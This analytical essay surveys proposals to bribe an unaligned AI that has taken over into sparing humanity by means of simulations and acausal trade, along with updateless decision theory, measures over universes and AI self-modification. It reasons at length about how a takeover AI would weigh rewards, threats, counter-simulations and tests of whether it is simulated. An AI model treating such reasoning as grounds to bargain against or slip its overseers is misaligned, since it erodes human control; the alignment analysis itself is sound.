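Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) turns the idea into a detailed proposal. If people build a superintelligent AI that shares their values and go on to settle a large part of the universe, Matolcsi wants them to spend a little of their wealth simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. In some of the simulations, an AI with other goals takes over, and the simulators watch what it does. If it stops anyone from building a rival, leaves people alone and rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators reveal themselves and give it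 ten planets in their own universe. An AI that harms people, or that investigates whether it is in a simulation before rewriting its code, gets at most a computer to run on.

Matolcsi hopes to save people in unsimulated worlds where an AI has taken over. That AI can't tell its situation from the simulated ones. If it wants paperclips, sparing the Earth means giving up one planet if its world is real and gaining ten if its world is a simulation, and either way it can conquer everything else. As it spreads, it will become more confident that its world is real, since few simulators would run so large a simulation, but by then it will have made a binding promise to spare the Earth. The promise makes an AI that updates on its observations behave like an updateless one.

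Matolcsi himself would give ten planets to an AI that left everybody alone. He would reduce that amount for each person the AI killed while taking over, and give two planets if it let only some people survive. He would add up to ten more for improvements to the Earth. He published these terms partly so that an AI might read them and infer that people in more successful worlds intend to compensate it.

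Matolcsi accepts that his proposal is an acausal trade, in which people who succeed give up ten planets so that people who fail can keep one. Somebody who wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is, should reject this trade. Matolcsi has some sympathy with that view, but he would make the trade because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

### How much does a simulated copy weigh?

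In the discussion under his post, Matolcsi supposes that half of all civilizations keep control of their AI, and that each of these runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. Two simulated AIs then take over for every real one, so an AI that knows only this should assign a probability of 2/3 to being in a simulation. It will also know other things, such as its planet's gravity and its maker's name, but these don't change the answer if it can't tell whether they are more typical of real worlds or simulated ones.

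The example counts a simulated AI as much as a real one. Suppose instead that each simulated copy weighs r times as much as a real one. The two copies together weigh 2r, and the probability of being in a simulation is

2r / (1 + 2r).

For r = 1 this is 2/3 again. For r = ½ it is ½, and for r = 2^(−10) it is only about 0.2 per cent. If the AI updates in this way and cares only about planets, it should make the promise when 10 × 2r > 1, which means r > 1/20. At r = 2^(−10), the simulators would have to offer more than 512 planets per copy, or keep offering 10 per copy and run at least 103 copies.

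Under the counting measure, r is 1 by definition. Under UDASSA, r depends on how many more bits it takes to locate the simulated AI than the real one. Matolcsi thinks both take the same number of bits, because in either case a program has to specify a branch of the universe, a planet, a time and a place. If running the AI on a computer made a difference, he would instead let life evolve on a real planet under a sky of fake stars. A commenter objects that locating the simulated AI takes extra bits, because the program has to find a spacefaring civilization and then one of its simulations.

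A simulated AI need not lose the thousands of bits that simulated people might, because the real AI is also a program on a computer and simulators could run it on similar hardware. Landmarks could raise or lower r. If "the first AI to take over in this galaxy" is a short description, it favours the real AI, but simulators could run their copy at a landmark of their own, such as the centre of the home world H.

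A speed measure lowers r because the simulators come later. If our descendants ran the simulations when the universe was 100 times its present age, r would be about 1/100 and the probability of being in a simulation about 2 per cent. For simulators in the distant world D, r would be about 2^(−100) if length counts once. These figures assume that copies add weight. If copies share weight instead, the two copies count as one, and the probability falls from 2/3 to 1/2 even with r = 1.

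### The decision without updating

An updateless AI doesn't need the probability that it is in a simulation. Let W be the weight of the worlds in which people kept control and will pay, and F the weight of the worlds in which an AI took over. If the simulators hand over P planets in each paying world, and sparing people costs the AI C planets in each world it has taken over, it should spare them when

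W × P > F × C.

In Matolcsi's example W and F are equal, P is 20 and C is 1, so the AI should spare people.

The number of simulations matters here only because it affects the total reward. One copy that earns 20 planets is as good as two that earn ten each, and an accurate prediction without any copy would do just as well. Several commenters made this point, and Matolcsi agrees that it holds for an ideal reasoner. He would still run a million simulations giving ten planets each rather than one giving ten million, because the first AI to take over may reason causally, as many people do, and be swayed only by the thought that it is probably in a simulation itself. Running the simulations should take few resources compared with the reward.

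Location costs don't affect the updateless AI's decision either. Suppose r is 2^(−10) because a simulated AI is ten bits harder to find. An AI that updates keeps its planet because it is almost sure that its world is real. The updateless AI gives up the planet because that policy earns 20 planets in the worlds where it is rewarded, however hard the simulated copy is to find. Dai drew this lesson from his mad scientist example, concluding that a decision needs weights for outcomes and not for observers. Location costs would matter only if the AI valued paperclips according to how easily a program could find them.

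The choice between a simplicity measure and a speed measure makes little difference if the worlds that reward the AI are alternative versions of our own. These worlds have the same laws and nearly the same history as ours, so their programs have about the same length and running time. The ratio of W to F then depends on how often civilizations like ours succeed.

### Do the paying worlds weigh enough?

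Before Matolcsi's post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued that decision theory won't save people from a hostile AI. His main objection is that W may be almost zero. Somebody who gives people a 20 per cent chance of keeping control may simply not know whether the problem is easy or hard. If it is hard, people may fail in nearly every branch of a quantum universe, rather than in 80 per cent of them. If success would take 75 independent quantum events, each with even odds, the worlds that succeed have only 2^(−75) of the weight. People in those worlds would struggle to buy a single star for people in the others, even if they offered everything they had.

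That figure is for a star, and sparing only a planet should mean giving up less. But Matolcsi points out that the main loss from sparing people may come from delay, because the fastest way to expand might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes permanently unreachable each year. Allowing for aliens who might claim territory first, he estimates that a year's delay would lose no more than one part in 100 million.

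This changes the threshold a lot. If people in the successful worlds gave everything they had, they could compensate an AI for a delay that lost it one part in 100 million only if W were more than 10^(−8) of F, or about 2^(−27). Twenty-seven coincidences would be too many, and 75 would be far too many. Matolcsi expects people to give closer to one part in ten million, so W would have to be more than a tenth of F. A delay of a month would lower both thresholds by a factor of twelve.

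Matolcsi replies that the successful worlds need not have split from ours recently. Even if success is out of reach for the people now alive, a civilization that diverged from ours 200 years ago may have had a good chance. Soares agrees that 75 coincidences spread over 50 years could change a lot, since they affect who is born. But he thinks the people who would care most about us are those who split off recently, and hardly any of them survive. Those who split off long ago survive more often, but they have far more doomed relatives to look after and may not single us out.

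Matolcsi and another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, also argued that Soares's pessimism doesn't fit his choice of work. A single quantum event before his birth could have replaced him with somebody else. If his career lowers the risk of a takeover by one part in ten billion, then one such event can change the odds by about that much, which is vastly more than 2^(−75). Soares answered that he doesn't know which way things are determined, and that he is motivated by the worlds where his choices matter. He had meant his figure as a threshold, not as an estimate of W.

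The argument does count against a W as small as 2^(−75), at least if one looks back a few decades. But it doesn't make the trade worthwhile by itself, because one part in ten billion is about 2^(−33), which is still too little to compensate for a year's delay at the upper end of Matolcsi's estimate, as Greenblatt more or less acknowledges.

### Can an AI tell that its world is real?

Soares also doubts that simulators could fool the AI. He argued in 2022 that an AI would notice that the real world contains much more computing power than any simulation people could run today. Matolcsi accepts this for present-day simulators, but the simulators he has in mind would control a large part of a universe and could interfere with the AI's senses and even its thoughts. An AI that doesn't know the physics of the simulators' world has no obvious way to test whether it is in a simulation.

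Soares then offered a subtler version, using the analogy of a gas released from a corner of a box long ago. It is easy to invent a plausible arrangement of the particles, but very hard to invent one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Likewise, simulators who invent a plausible planet with a plausible hostile AI will almost never hit on one that physics produces.

Suppose only one in 1,024 of the AIs they invent is of a kind that really arises. If an AI can tell that its own kind really arises, it can ignore the others, and then there are only 2 × 2^(−10) simulated AIs like it for each real one. In effect r is 2^(−10), and the AI is 99.8 per cent sure that its world is real. Unlike a location cost, this discount also affects an updateless AI, because it can choose a policy for its own kind alone. The 20 planets shrink to 20/1,024, or about 0.02, which is less than the one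 planet it would give up.

The weak point is the assumption that the AI can tell which kinds of AI really occur. Matolcsi sees no reason why an AI that has only just taken over should know this better than a superintelligent civilization. If it doesn't, it can't discount the invented kinds, and the answer goes back to 2/3.

A similar argument applies when the simulators don't know whether a hostile AI would want paperclips, gold obelisks or something else. If there are 2^100 possible goals, no civilization could devote ten planets to each, but it can pick one goal by a quantum lottery. An AI with any given goal rules 2^(−100) of the lost worlds and receives its ten planets in 2^(−100) of the successful ones. These factors cancel, so the offer remains ten planets for one, provided that the lottery gives each goal about the right odds.

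Matolcsi and Soares agreed to bet $100 each on how three judges would assess their disagreement. While they were drafting the terms, Soares conceded that this part of his argument was wrong. Simulators wouldn't even have to invent AIs to simulate, because they could hide near planets where life has evolved and wait for a hostile AI to be built on one of them. An AI should then accept the simulators' offers as long as it can't predict any difference between the goals of real AIs and those of simulated ones.

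But Soares thinks that the concession makes the simulation unnecessary. Space travelers could ask any AI they met whether it had kept a copy of its makers, and buy the copy for a star. An AI that expected such buyers would have a reason to store its makers before killing them. The buyers might be kind, or they might want human minds for purposes of their own, so Soares expects the result to be strange and not necessarily nice. This trade takes place inside one universe, so the AI doesn't need a measure over world-programs to judge it.

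### Insurance before the odds are known

Greenblatt proposed a different source for the resources used to persuade an AI to spare its makers. Imagine three planets of equal weight, each with an independent 50 per cent chance that an AI will take over. The inhabitants agree that any planet that keeps control will spend up to a thousandth of its resources on persuading the AIs on the others to spare their makers. The agreement lowers each species' chance of dying from 1/2 to 1/8, because a species then dies only if all three planets lose control. No planet needs a good chance of keeping control, as long as some planet in the pool does so often enough to provide the resources for the rest.

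Soares compared this to a smoker trying to join a health insurance pool whose other members can see his large tumour. Competent civilizations may likewise be able to work out that they were never in much danger, and will then prefer to insure with others like them. Greenblatt answered that everybody would want to sign up before finding out how much danger they were in, as in counterfactual mugging.

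They also disagree about how independent the planets are. Suppose all three cases depend only on whether it is easy or hard to build an AI that shares its makers' values. If it is easy, nobody needs insurance, and if it is hard, nobody can provide it. Greenblatt thinks some civilizations would succeed even if it is hard, and that one in a thousand succeeding would be enough. Soares thinks failures could be much more closely linked.

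None of the measures over world-programs can settle this, because whether the problem is easy may be a mathematical fact, the same in every world. No program computes a world in which a false mathematical claim is true. An updateless agent that wants insurance against such a fact needs weights for impossible cases, which must come from something like the "mathematical intuition" that Dai assumed. Soares thinks an agent who faces a bet on a mathematical fact should normally work out the answer first, and he is suspicious of any contract that becomes void if one thinks about it. Another commenter replied that an AI could leave such a fact unexamined, just as it could decline to calculate a distant digit of π, because its own reasoning doesn't depend on the answer. That commenter guessed that some sort of insurance would give people a 30 per cent chance of surviving to a substantial extent if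 ways of surviving that use fewer resources failed.

Compensation could also come from civilizations unlike ours. Greenblatt conservatively guesses that evolved species control 1 per cent of everything by weight and would spend a millionth of that on saving others. Together they would offer one part in 100 million, which is just enough to make up for a year's delay at the top of Matolcsi's range, or about 50 years' delay if only Ord's receding galaxies count.

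The measure matters much more for these traders, since they may live under other laws. Under the simplicity measure, D's inhabitants could secure the safety of people in H by offering the AI a speck of dust. Under the speed measure that counts length once, they would have to offer 2^100 planets to match one in H, so the AI could ignore them.

Soares suspects that distant sympathizers would simulate the dead species and let the simulated people go on living, rather than give the hostile AI planets in exchange for sparing the species. Someone who thinks this isn't real survival presumably gives such simulations little weight. But then the hostile AI may give just as little weight to planets it receives in the same distant places.

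All of these schemes depend on the winners wanting to hand over the reward once they are safe. One commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend his fortune on comic books, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a solemn promise to spend one part in 100 million of it that way. The commenter answered that money matters less to people the more they have, but that this may not be true of planets. Matolcsi eventually promised only to advocate the scheme and spend his own resources on it if no serious new objection came up. An AI unsure whether anybody will hand over the reward can reduce W × P accordingly. If it thinks the chance is one half, Matolcsi's 20 planets become ten, and it should still accept.

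Timing is a harder problem because, as Greenblatt notes, sparing people hinders an AI most during the takeover, when it is least able to predict what distant civilizations will do. Matolcsi admits that if killing a billion people made an AI much more likely to win, the loss of a few planets wouldn't stop it. He therefore claims only that his plan makes everyone's death less likely, not that it would prevent mass deaths.

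### Rival simulators

People could simulate a young AI, but an AI that has taken over could also run copies of its earlier self and reward those that ignored people. If people keep control in one world out of a hundred and run 10,000 simulations there, the AIs in the other 99 worlds would need to run only about 101 each to match them. An AI that updates by counting copies would then think people and AIs equally likely to be simulating it.

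If it wants as many paperclips as possible, though, such rewards should not influence it. The winning AI would have turned those planets into paperclips anyway, so giving them to a copy with the same goal adds nothing to the total. Only the people's planets would otherwise have held something other than paperclips. Counter-simulations have more force with an AI that wants to survive, because each rewarded copy is another survivor. Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to reason about this case.

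Other simulators might reward an AI for something else, such as making corkscrews, and an AI that takes every simulator seriously has to add up all their demands, each multiplied by the weight of the worlds where the simulators live. Matolcsi expects people to win the bidding for the Earth, because some of them would give far more than a planet to save it and few others especially want it. If an AI simply counts copies, whoever runs the most has the advantage. Several commenters expected such an AI to lose everything to one simulator after another, which would leave people little to gain from it.

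One commenter applied the argument to people, suggesting that if crows had evolved further, their descendants might now be simulating us to see how we treat crows. Matolcsi agrees that we should treat animals well but finds this case weaker, because no crow 50 million years ago feared losing to the primates and wished for such a scheme. His best guess at what our own simulators would want is what he already thinks is right, so he concludes that living in a simulation shouldn't change much of what people do.

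### Refusing to play along

An AI might instead refuse on principle to do what simulators want, so that they gain no influence by simulating it. Whether refusing benefits the AI depends on what the simulators would have done to it.

Suppose that simulators threaten to destroy ten planets' worth of paperclips in their own world for every copy of the AI that fails to spare people. Assume that there is one copy and that the two worlds have equal weight. If the AI gives in, it loses one planet's worth of paperclips. If it refuses, it loses nothing if the simulators foresee the refusal and drop the plan, and ten planets' worth if they carry on. Refusing is therefore better when the probability that they carry on is below one in ten. An AI with a reputation for giving in would also attract more threats, which is why Soares expects a capable AI to ignore them.

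Matolcsi's simulators instead offer the AI ten planets in exchange for one. If they foresee a refusal, they keep their ten and the AI keeps its one, so the AI misses a net gain of nine. A policy of ignoring all simulators therefore protects the AI from threats but also makes it miss every good offer.

A more selective policy would compare the simulators' plan with what they would have done if they had known that the AI would never respond to them. If the plan leaves the AI worse off than that would have, it is a threat and the AI should refuse. Otherwise, the AI can consider the plan on its merits. Simulators then gain nothing by threatening the AI but can still trade with it. This test is hard to apply because the AI must know what simulators it has never met would otherwise have done.

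Whether an AI should defer also depends on how it values its copies. Matolcsi suggests different terms for an AI that cares only about its own survival. Under these terms, the AI is sure to survive if it hands power to a successor that shares human values, has a 50 per cent chance if it only spares people, and has at most a 25 per cent chance if it does neither. Suppose there are 99 simulated copies for each real one, all with equal weight, and the AI does neither. On average, at most 24.75 of the simulated copies survive, plus the real one.

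If the AI wants as many survivors as possible, even the worst terms leave it better off, with 25.75 survivors instead of the one it would have had without simulations. If it wants a high proportion of its copies to survive, it is worse off, because the simulations have reduced that proportion from 100 per cent to about 26 per cent. Matolcsi wants every AI in his simulations to benefit from its creation, partly so that nobody can call his terms a threat. But they are a threat by the standards of an AI that cares about the proportion, and it should refuse them unless it expects the simulators to go ahead anyway.

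## Do other universes outweigh the agent's own?

An updateless agent adds up consequences over every world-program, even if no simulator ever makes it an offer. Worlds it will never see can therefore count for more in the total than the one it lives in. Suppose the agent is choosing between two policies. The first does better in the home world H, by an amount Δ(H), and the second does better in the distant world D, by an amount Δ(D). If the choice makes no difference anywhere else, the second policy wins when

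w(D) × Δ(D) > w(H) × Δ(H),

where w(D) and w(H) are the weights of the two worlds.

Under the simplicity measure, D has 2^100 times the weight of H. The second policy is better if the difference it makes in D is more than 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31), of the difference the first policy makes at home. If the first policy saved the whole Earth, the second would have to save about five milligrams of something equally valuable per gram in D. Under the speed measure that counts length once, H has 2^100 times the weight of D, and the second policy would have to save more than 2^100 Earths to be better.

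A heavily weighted world can also be irrelevant to the agent's choice. If nobody in D copies, simulates or predicts the agent, and nothing else there depends on what the agent's algorithm returns, D's history is the same under both policies, so Δ(D) is zero however short D's program is.

The agent usually can't be sure of this, because the people of D might reward the second policy with something as large as what is at stake at home, or they might give the same reward for the first. D then determines which policy is better if the probabilities of the two rewards differ by more than 2^(−100). An agent with no information about D may put the difference at zero, but any reason to think that D's inhabitants would prefer one policy, such as a guess that evolved creatures like others to help them, will probably make the difference much larger than 2^(−100). Under the simplicity measure, the agent's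 choice can therefore depend on very weak guesses about D.

### An agent alone in its world

S, the cut-down simulation, always contains the agent, so the agent's policy always makes a difference there. The difference is small, because nobody else lives in S. Suppose the agent can spend an evening helping other people or enjoying itself. Helping costs it 1 unit of enjoyment in both worlds, and in H it also brings other people K units. Helping is the better policy if

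w(H) × (K − 1) > w(S).

Under the simplicity measure, S has 2^(−50) of H's weight, so the agent should help if K is even slightly above 1, much as it would if S didn't exist. Under the speed measure that counts length once, K has to be more than 2^250, or about 2 × 10^75, which is far more than any act of kindness could achieve. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik, 2016) quotes Nick Bostrom's estimate that the far future might contain 10^52 people. If each of them had 30,000 evenings, saving them all would be worth 3 × 10^56, and the agent should still stay in and enjoy itself. Schmidhuber's prior has a threshold of about 10^60, so it leads to the same advice. These results assume that S has a program of only 1,050 bits, though a real person's memories would fill far more.

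An agent that updates on its observations can reach the selfish answer even with the simplicity measure. Under UDASSA, an agent at an ordinary place in H has a weight of 2^(−1300). S contains little besides the agent, so perhaps 10 bits are enough to locate it there, for a weight of 2^(−1060). The updating agent concludes that it is in S, at odds of 2^240 to 1, and helps nobody unless K is greater than 2^240. The updateless agent weighs worlds, not observers, so the 290 extra bits needed to locate the agent in H don't affect its choice.

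The two agents also treat D differently. If D's inhabitants run a copy of the agent at an ordinary place, the updating agent gives odds of 2^100 to 1 that it is that copy. If they only deduce what the agent would do, nobody in D has its observations, so the updating agent ignores D. The updateless agent takes both cases into account.

### Richer universes

Some writers think an agent should welcome the chance to affect other worlds. Bostrom uses the term *astronomical waste* for the value lost while the universe's energy and matter go unused. Dai (2018), in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, suggests that our universe may be too small to be the main concern of a total utilitarian, someone who wants as much well-being as possible. If every mathematical structure exists, some universes have far more computing power than ours, and some of those probably contain simulations of us.

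Dai lists ways we might get from such a simulation into the richer universe. We might exploit a flaw in the simulators' software or psychology. They might let us out because they think it right or want someone to talk to. We might also have influence without being in a simulation. In a universe with halting oracles, someone may ask an oracle a question whose answer depends on what we decide, and superintelligent beings may be able to reason about our decisions without running us step by step.

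Dai had proposed a different argument in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014). It uses a model by Bostrom and Toby Ord in which someone unsure about ethics imagines a parliament, where each moral view has delegates in proportion to its credibility. Suppose total utilitarians hold half the seats, and the other half belongs to a view that wants only a comfortable life for oneself and one's family. The universe may be small or have a billion times the resources, with equal weight on each possibility. The utilitarians will give up their votes in the small universe in return for the other side's votes in the large one, which are worth a billion times as much to them. The other side gets just as much comfort from either universe, so a small bonus is enough to persuade it. If the universe turns out to be small, the utilitarians have no say. Dai suggests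 that even a total utilitarian should therefore act as if this deal had already been made, and care less about astronomical waste in our universe.

The argument depends on the measure. Under the simplicity measure, a universe a billion times as rich may weigh almost as much as ours, but under a speed measure, its longer running time cancels its advantage in size. The utilitarians would then gain nothing overall by trading all their votes in the small universe for the other side's votes in the large one, so they would try to keep some.

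Dai isn't sure whether his 2018 argument is a *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger gets someone's wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money. He thinks the resemblance is loose, since he isn't asking anyone to pay. He wants a superintelligence descended from us to use some of this universe's resources to find out whether we can influence richer universes, and only then to act. Until then, he wants people to become better at philosophy and to build AI that can correct its users' philosophical mistakes, because experiments won't reveal errors in this kind of reasoning. One reviewer of the post agreed that people today shouldn't try to bargain with other universes.

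We would give up little by following this advice, and it makes sense even for someone who thinks Dai is probably wrong. But it postpones the question of what the superintelligence should conclude, and depends on our descendants not committing themselves before they understand what they are committing to.

### Acting for all one's copies

Tomasik's argument favours helping nearby people and animals. Many altruists hold that improving the far future matters vastly more than helping anyone now, because the future could contain many more minds. Tomasik replies that a large future would also contain many simulations of people like us, most of them short. Trying to improve the far future can succeed only in the original world, while helping one's neighbours also works in every simulation that includes them.

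Suppose the near-term Earth contains an amount of experience E, and that civilizations like ours go on to compute N on average, where N is 10^30 times E. If they spend a fraction F of this on simulating planets at our stage, there are F × N/E simulated copies of each of us for every original. With Tomasik's guess of one in a million for F, that is 10^24. He also guesses that future experience is 10^4 times as valuable to influence, because it may be more intense and easier to control, but that we are only a thousandth as good at influencing it. Without simulations, working for the far future would be

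10^4 × 10^(−3) × 10^30 = 10^31

times as valuable as helping now. Multiplying the value of helping now by 10^24 copies reduces that lead to 10^7.

By Tomasik's figures, the far future still matters ten million times more than the near term. A larger future no longer increases that ratio, because doubling the future's size also doubles the number of simulated copies, and the two effects cancel. He thinks the inputs are rough enough that the conclusion could be reversed.

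The obvious reply, that one should act as if one were the original because only then are the stakes enormous, assumes that the agent chooses for only one of its copies. Tomasik quotes a quip that someone who believes he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon, even if everybody else with that belief is in an asylum, because his actions matter so much if he is right. If the agent instead chooses for all of its copies, helping now also has enormous stakes, because 10^24 simulated agents do the same. Even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that such simulations exist, the expected number of copies is 10^22, and the far future outweighs helping now by a factor of 10^9 instead of 10^31.

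The calculation uses the counting measure. Tomasik considers the objection that a simulated person has a longer address than a biological one and so deserves less weight. If each simulated copy, along with everyone it helps, had 2^(−40) of the original's weight, the far future's lead would grow from 10^7 to about 10^19. But Tomasik points out that the digital minds of the far future would also have long addresses. If their weight is reduced by the same factor, the lead returns to 10^7. He leaves the detailed calculation open, and it could come out either way, depending on whether simulated Earths or far-future minds have longer addresses.

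Tomasik also worries about what simulators would do with the computing power that a good deed saves. Suppose people reduce the number of wild animals by 10 per cent to prevent suffering. If the animals take up nearly all the computing power of a simulated Earth, the simulators could use the savings to run about 10 per cent more Earths, with almost as much suffering in total as before. If the simulators need only a fixed number of Earths for their research, total suffering falls. The same policy can therefore prevent very different amounts of suffering in two simulations of equal weight.

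### How much authority does the simplicity measure have?

These arguments can upset ordinary priorities. *A Stranger Priority* (Carlsmith, 2022) examines how anthropic reasoning, simulation arguments and infinite ethics could undermine the simplest case for strong longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is the key moral priority of our time. In an essay on the universal distribution, Carlsmith also questions whether there are good reasons to use the simplicity measure, which gives D its lead.

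The best argument he knows for favouring short programs is that there are too many long ones. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 1,000 programs can each have a probability of a thousandth or more. Whatever threshold one picks, every program beyond some length must fall below it. But the weights can rise with length up to any finite length before they start to fall. Fewer than 2^1001 worlds have a shortest program of at most 1,000 bits, so a measure could give each of them 2^(−1002) and still have more than half of the total left for the rest. H and D would then be level. The simplicity measure's exact factor of two per bit therefore needs some other justification, such as the argument from random input.

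The usual defence of an arbitrary machine is that enough evidence will make the choice irrelevant. Carlsmith compares this to a student's explanation that she would have finished her homework in some finite amount of time. He doesn't know how much evidence it takes to overcome the difference between two typical machines, and he suspects it could be more than anyone collects in a lifetime.

One could choose a reference machine on which H outweighs D. If the machine had the laws of H built into it, H's program might shrink from 1,000 bits to 700, and H would outweigh D by a factor of 2^200. Someone suggested to Carlsmith that we should choose a machine on which our universe is simple, because we find ourselves in it. He finds this a strange way to treat evidence, which ought to change our conclusions and not our prior. The method can also support any conclusion, including that Bigfoot is in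 the next room.

Carlsmith also considers the hope that simplicity is objective, so that intelligent beings everywhere would agree on it. He worries that people who hope this are mistaking a habit of human brains for a feature of all possible worlds. He still thinks the measure could be the best formal starting point, and that many of its problems affect its rivals too. Those may be good enough reasons to use the measure to predict the weather, but they are poor reasons to sacrifice the Earth for five milligrams in D.

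### Value that levels off

Richer universes might not outweigh an agent's own if the agent doesn't value things in proportion to their quantity. One LessWrong commenter considered two equally simple universes, one with 10^20 of something and the other with 10^30. The commenter cared about both, but might care only twice as much about the larger one, or hardly more at all, and certainly not 10^10 times as much. People have reason to hold this view even if they don't favour their own universe, because few people's values are linear in the number of lives. The view considerably weakens Dai's appeal to richer universes.

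A bounded value function doesn't remove D's advantage in weight. Suppose an agent values x units of resources in a world at 1 − 2^(−x), which can never exceed 1. If D already has 200 units, the agent can improve D by at most 2^(−200). D has 2^100 times the weight of H, so this improvement is worth at most 2^(−100) in H, and H comes first. If D has only 50 units, the possible improvement is worth up to 2^50 in H, and D comes first. A bounded value function therefore helps H only if the distant worlds are already very well off.

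Placing the limit on the total value over all worlds wouldn't help either. If the agent knows the outcomes of its policies, the policy with the larger total is still better, even when the difference is tiny.

A stricter view is that a second copy of the same experience adds no moral value. This would weaken Tomasik's argument, since the simulated good deeds he counts mostly help the same people in the same way. He replies, following Bostrom, that if the universe is infinite, every possible human experience almost certainly happens somewhere whatever we do, so on this view nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure. Someone who stops caring about copies to avoid worrying about simulations might therefore have to stop caring about their neighbours too.

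### Limits on running time

Adding a limit of 2^500 steps to the simplicity measure puts H first, but a much lower limit leaves only S, and a high enough one puts D first again. Choosing the right limit requires knowing how many steps the home world takes, but an updateless agent is supposed to set its weights before it has seen anything. Unless there is an independent reason for the number, choosing it to put H first assumes the conclusion.

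A rule that an agent should consider only worlds it could compute would exclude H as well as D, because nobody in H can run H's program from the beginning to the present.

No time limit stops E, the small universe whose inhabitants evolve quickly, from outweighing H. Any limit that admits H also admits E, which has 2^50 times the weight of H. A gradual penalty on running time makes the problem worse, because it raises the weights of E and S further relative to H. Penalizing time therefore protects H only against vast, slow universes.

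### Updating before committing

*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* considers the question from the standpoint of the people who build an agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT). The post compares the sacrifices such an agent makes for other worlds to a tax. The builders know which universe they live in and care about what happens there, but the agent spends their resources on universes that they know are not theirs. The post calls this malign in much the same sense as the simplicity measure, and an alignment failure even if the agent can easily spare the resources.

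The usual argument for building updateless agents starts from games like counterfactual mugging. In the post's version, Omega tosses a coin. On tails it offers the agent $10, and on heads it pays $1,000 only if the agent would have refused the $10. An agent that expects the toss will therefore rewrite itself to refuse. An agent *tiles* if it would not choose to replace its own way of deciding, and updateless agents seem to tile. If every capable agent would make itself updateless, building any other kind seems pointless.

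*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives this argument some mathematical support. Earlier work on tiling studied agents that had to prove their actions met some standard, and ran into Löb's theorem, which severely limits how far a logical system can trust its own proofs. Demski and colleagues instead study agents that maximize expected utility, and sketch basic tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

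But an agent that wants to become updateless does so from that moment on, and it has no obvious reason to forget what it already knows. *Pitfalls* argues that designers should therefore build agents that update at least until they know more than their makers, and that commit to policies only afterwards. Such an agent would refuse the $10 if it heard about the game before the toss, but it might reasonably take the money if it first learned that the coin had landed tails and only then heard of Omega's offer. The post similarly advises people to be updateless, if at all, only with respect to a fairly recent set of beliefs.

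An agent might want to commit itself before it has learned enough. To prevent this, designers could deny it the ability to rewrite its own code until it reaches roughly human intelligence, give it a prior that makes it cautious about changing itself, or build it to trust only them to make the changes. Such an agent doesn't tile at first, which the post considers acceptable. Under another proposal, from the AI Alignment Forum, the agent does at each step what an updateless agent would do with the agent's own beliefs from some earlier time, and that earlier time advances without limit. The agent would pay Omega over a recent coin flip but would eventually accept any fact about its world.

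Updating removes D from consideration if D's people merely predict the agent, but not if they run a copy of it, because the copy sees exactly what the original sees. However much evidence the agent gathers, the simplicity measure still gives the copy 2^100 times the weight of the original. An agent that updates before committing therefore avoids the tax but becomes easier for simulators to deceive.

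*Pitfalls* also says that agents which commit too early probably won't come to power in our world. This is plausible, but the post gives no evidence for it, and an updateless agent whose prior happened to favour H would give up very little. The stronger argument is that evidence never changes an updateless agent's prior, so any difference between its prior and ours is permanent. Even people who accepted updateless decision theory would be unlikely to share a prior with the agent they built.

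The post's argument assumes that we care only about this universe, which is close to the conclusion it is meant to support. Dai, who hopes that our descendants will influence richer universes, might call the tax an investment. But designers who care only about their own universe have a good reason not to build an agent that cares about other universes.

### Acting as if unsimulated

For an agent that updates, the remaining threat is simulations that look just like its own universe. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argued in 2026 that such scenarios are improbable before any evidence, because they are sceptical scenarios. He compares them to worlds that match ours in everything we have observed but are completely different everywhere else. People already have to give those worlds little weight to learn anything from experience, so the low weight has a justification besides favouring the agent's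 own universe. However, it conflicts with the simplicity measure, under which a copy in D has more weight than the original. Schwarz's principle also doesn't determine how improbable the scenarios are, which matters because a large enough reward in a simulator's world could outweigh a low probability.

Matolcsi arrives at a similar practice in a different way. He believes that under any formal prior he is probably in a simulation, but he says in *Probabilities are not the right concept* that he mostly acts as if he weren't. For everyday questions, such as whether it will rain, he asks how he would bet if the prize were a happy planet appearing far away, assuming that the world is material and nobody is simulating it. For questions that this assumption would already answer, such as whether he is in a simulation, he refuses to give a probability and asks what action is being considered.

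The domination condition supports part of the refusal. In a comment under *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi argues that simulators can manipulate an agent's probabilities much more easily than its expected values. A tiny simulation has too little at stake to change the agent's decisions, but a large simulation, or a promise of something in the simulators' own universe, is a real offer that the agent should take into account.

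This works as long as there are too few tiny simulations to make up for how little is at stake in each. With Tomasik's 10^24 copies, there could be enough if the simulated Earths are full of people and animals who can suffer.

### Caring more about home

If a world's weight represents how much the agent cares about it, the agent might say that it cares most about its own. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, defended interpreting weights as degrees of caring in a dialogue on LessWrong. One speaker prepares for simple observations because he cares more about what happens if he makes them, and he can't see how this differs from expecting them. The other asks whether he cares more about our world than about a world in Conway's Game of Life. The first speaker doesn't know which is simpler, but he says it hardly matters, because he can change our world much more easily.

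This reply gives priority to the agent's own universe because the agent has more influence there. It is a good reply if nobody in the Game of Life predicts or copies the agent. Otherwise, the agent needs to know how much simpler that universe is than its own, because a simplicity advantage of 100 bits would outweigh almost any difference in influence.

Carlsmith is wary of people who reinterpret simplicity as a kind of love as soon as someone challenges them to justify it. He would take the idea more seriously from somebody who set out to replace the whole theory of evidence and worked through the consequences. The reading does fit some things that people care about. Another commenter suggested asking whether you would pay a penny now to save your family in a hypothetical situation. Most people would pay if the situation were one where a distant digit of π is even, and also if it were one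 where the digit is odd, although one of the two is impossible.

The caring view doesn't by itself give the agent's own universe more weight, so the agent has to add that preference. Adding it assumes the conclusion, but this is harmless if the weights are values, since people don't have to justify caring more about their own children. However, agents who each favour their own universe have less to gain from trading with one another.

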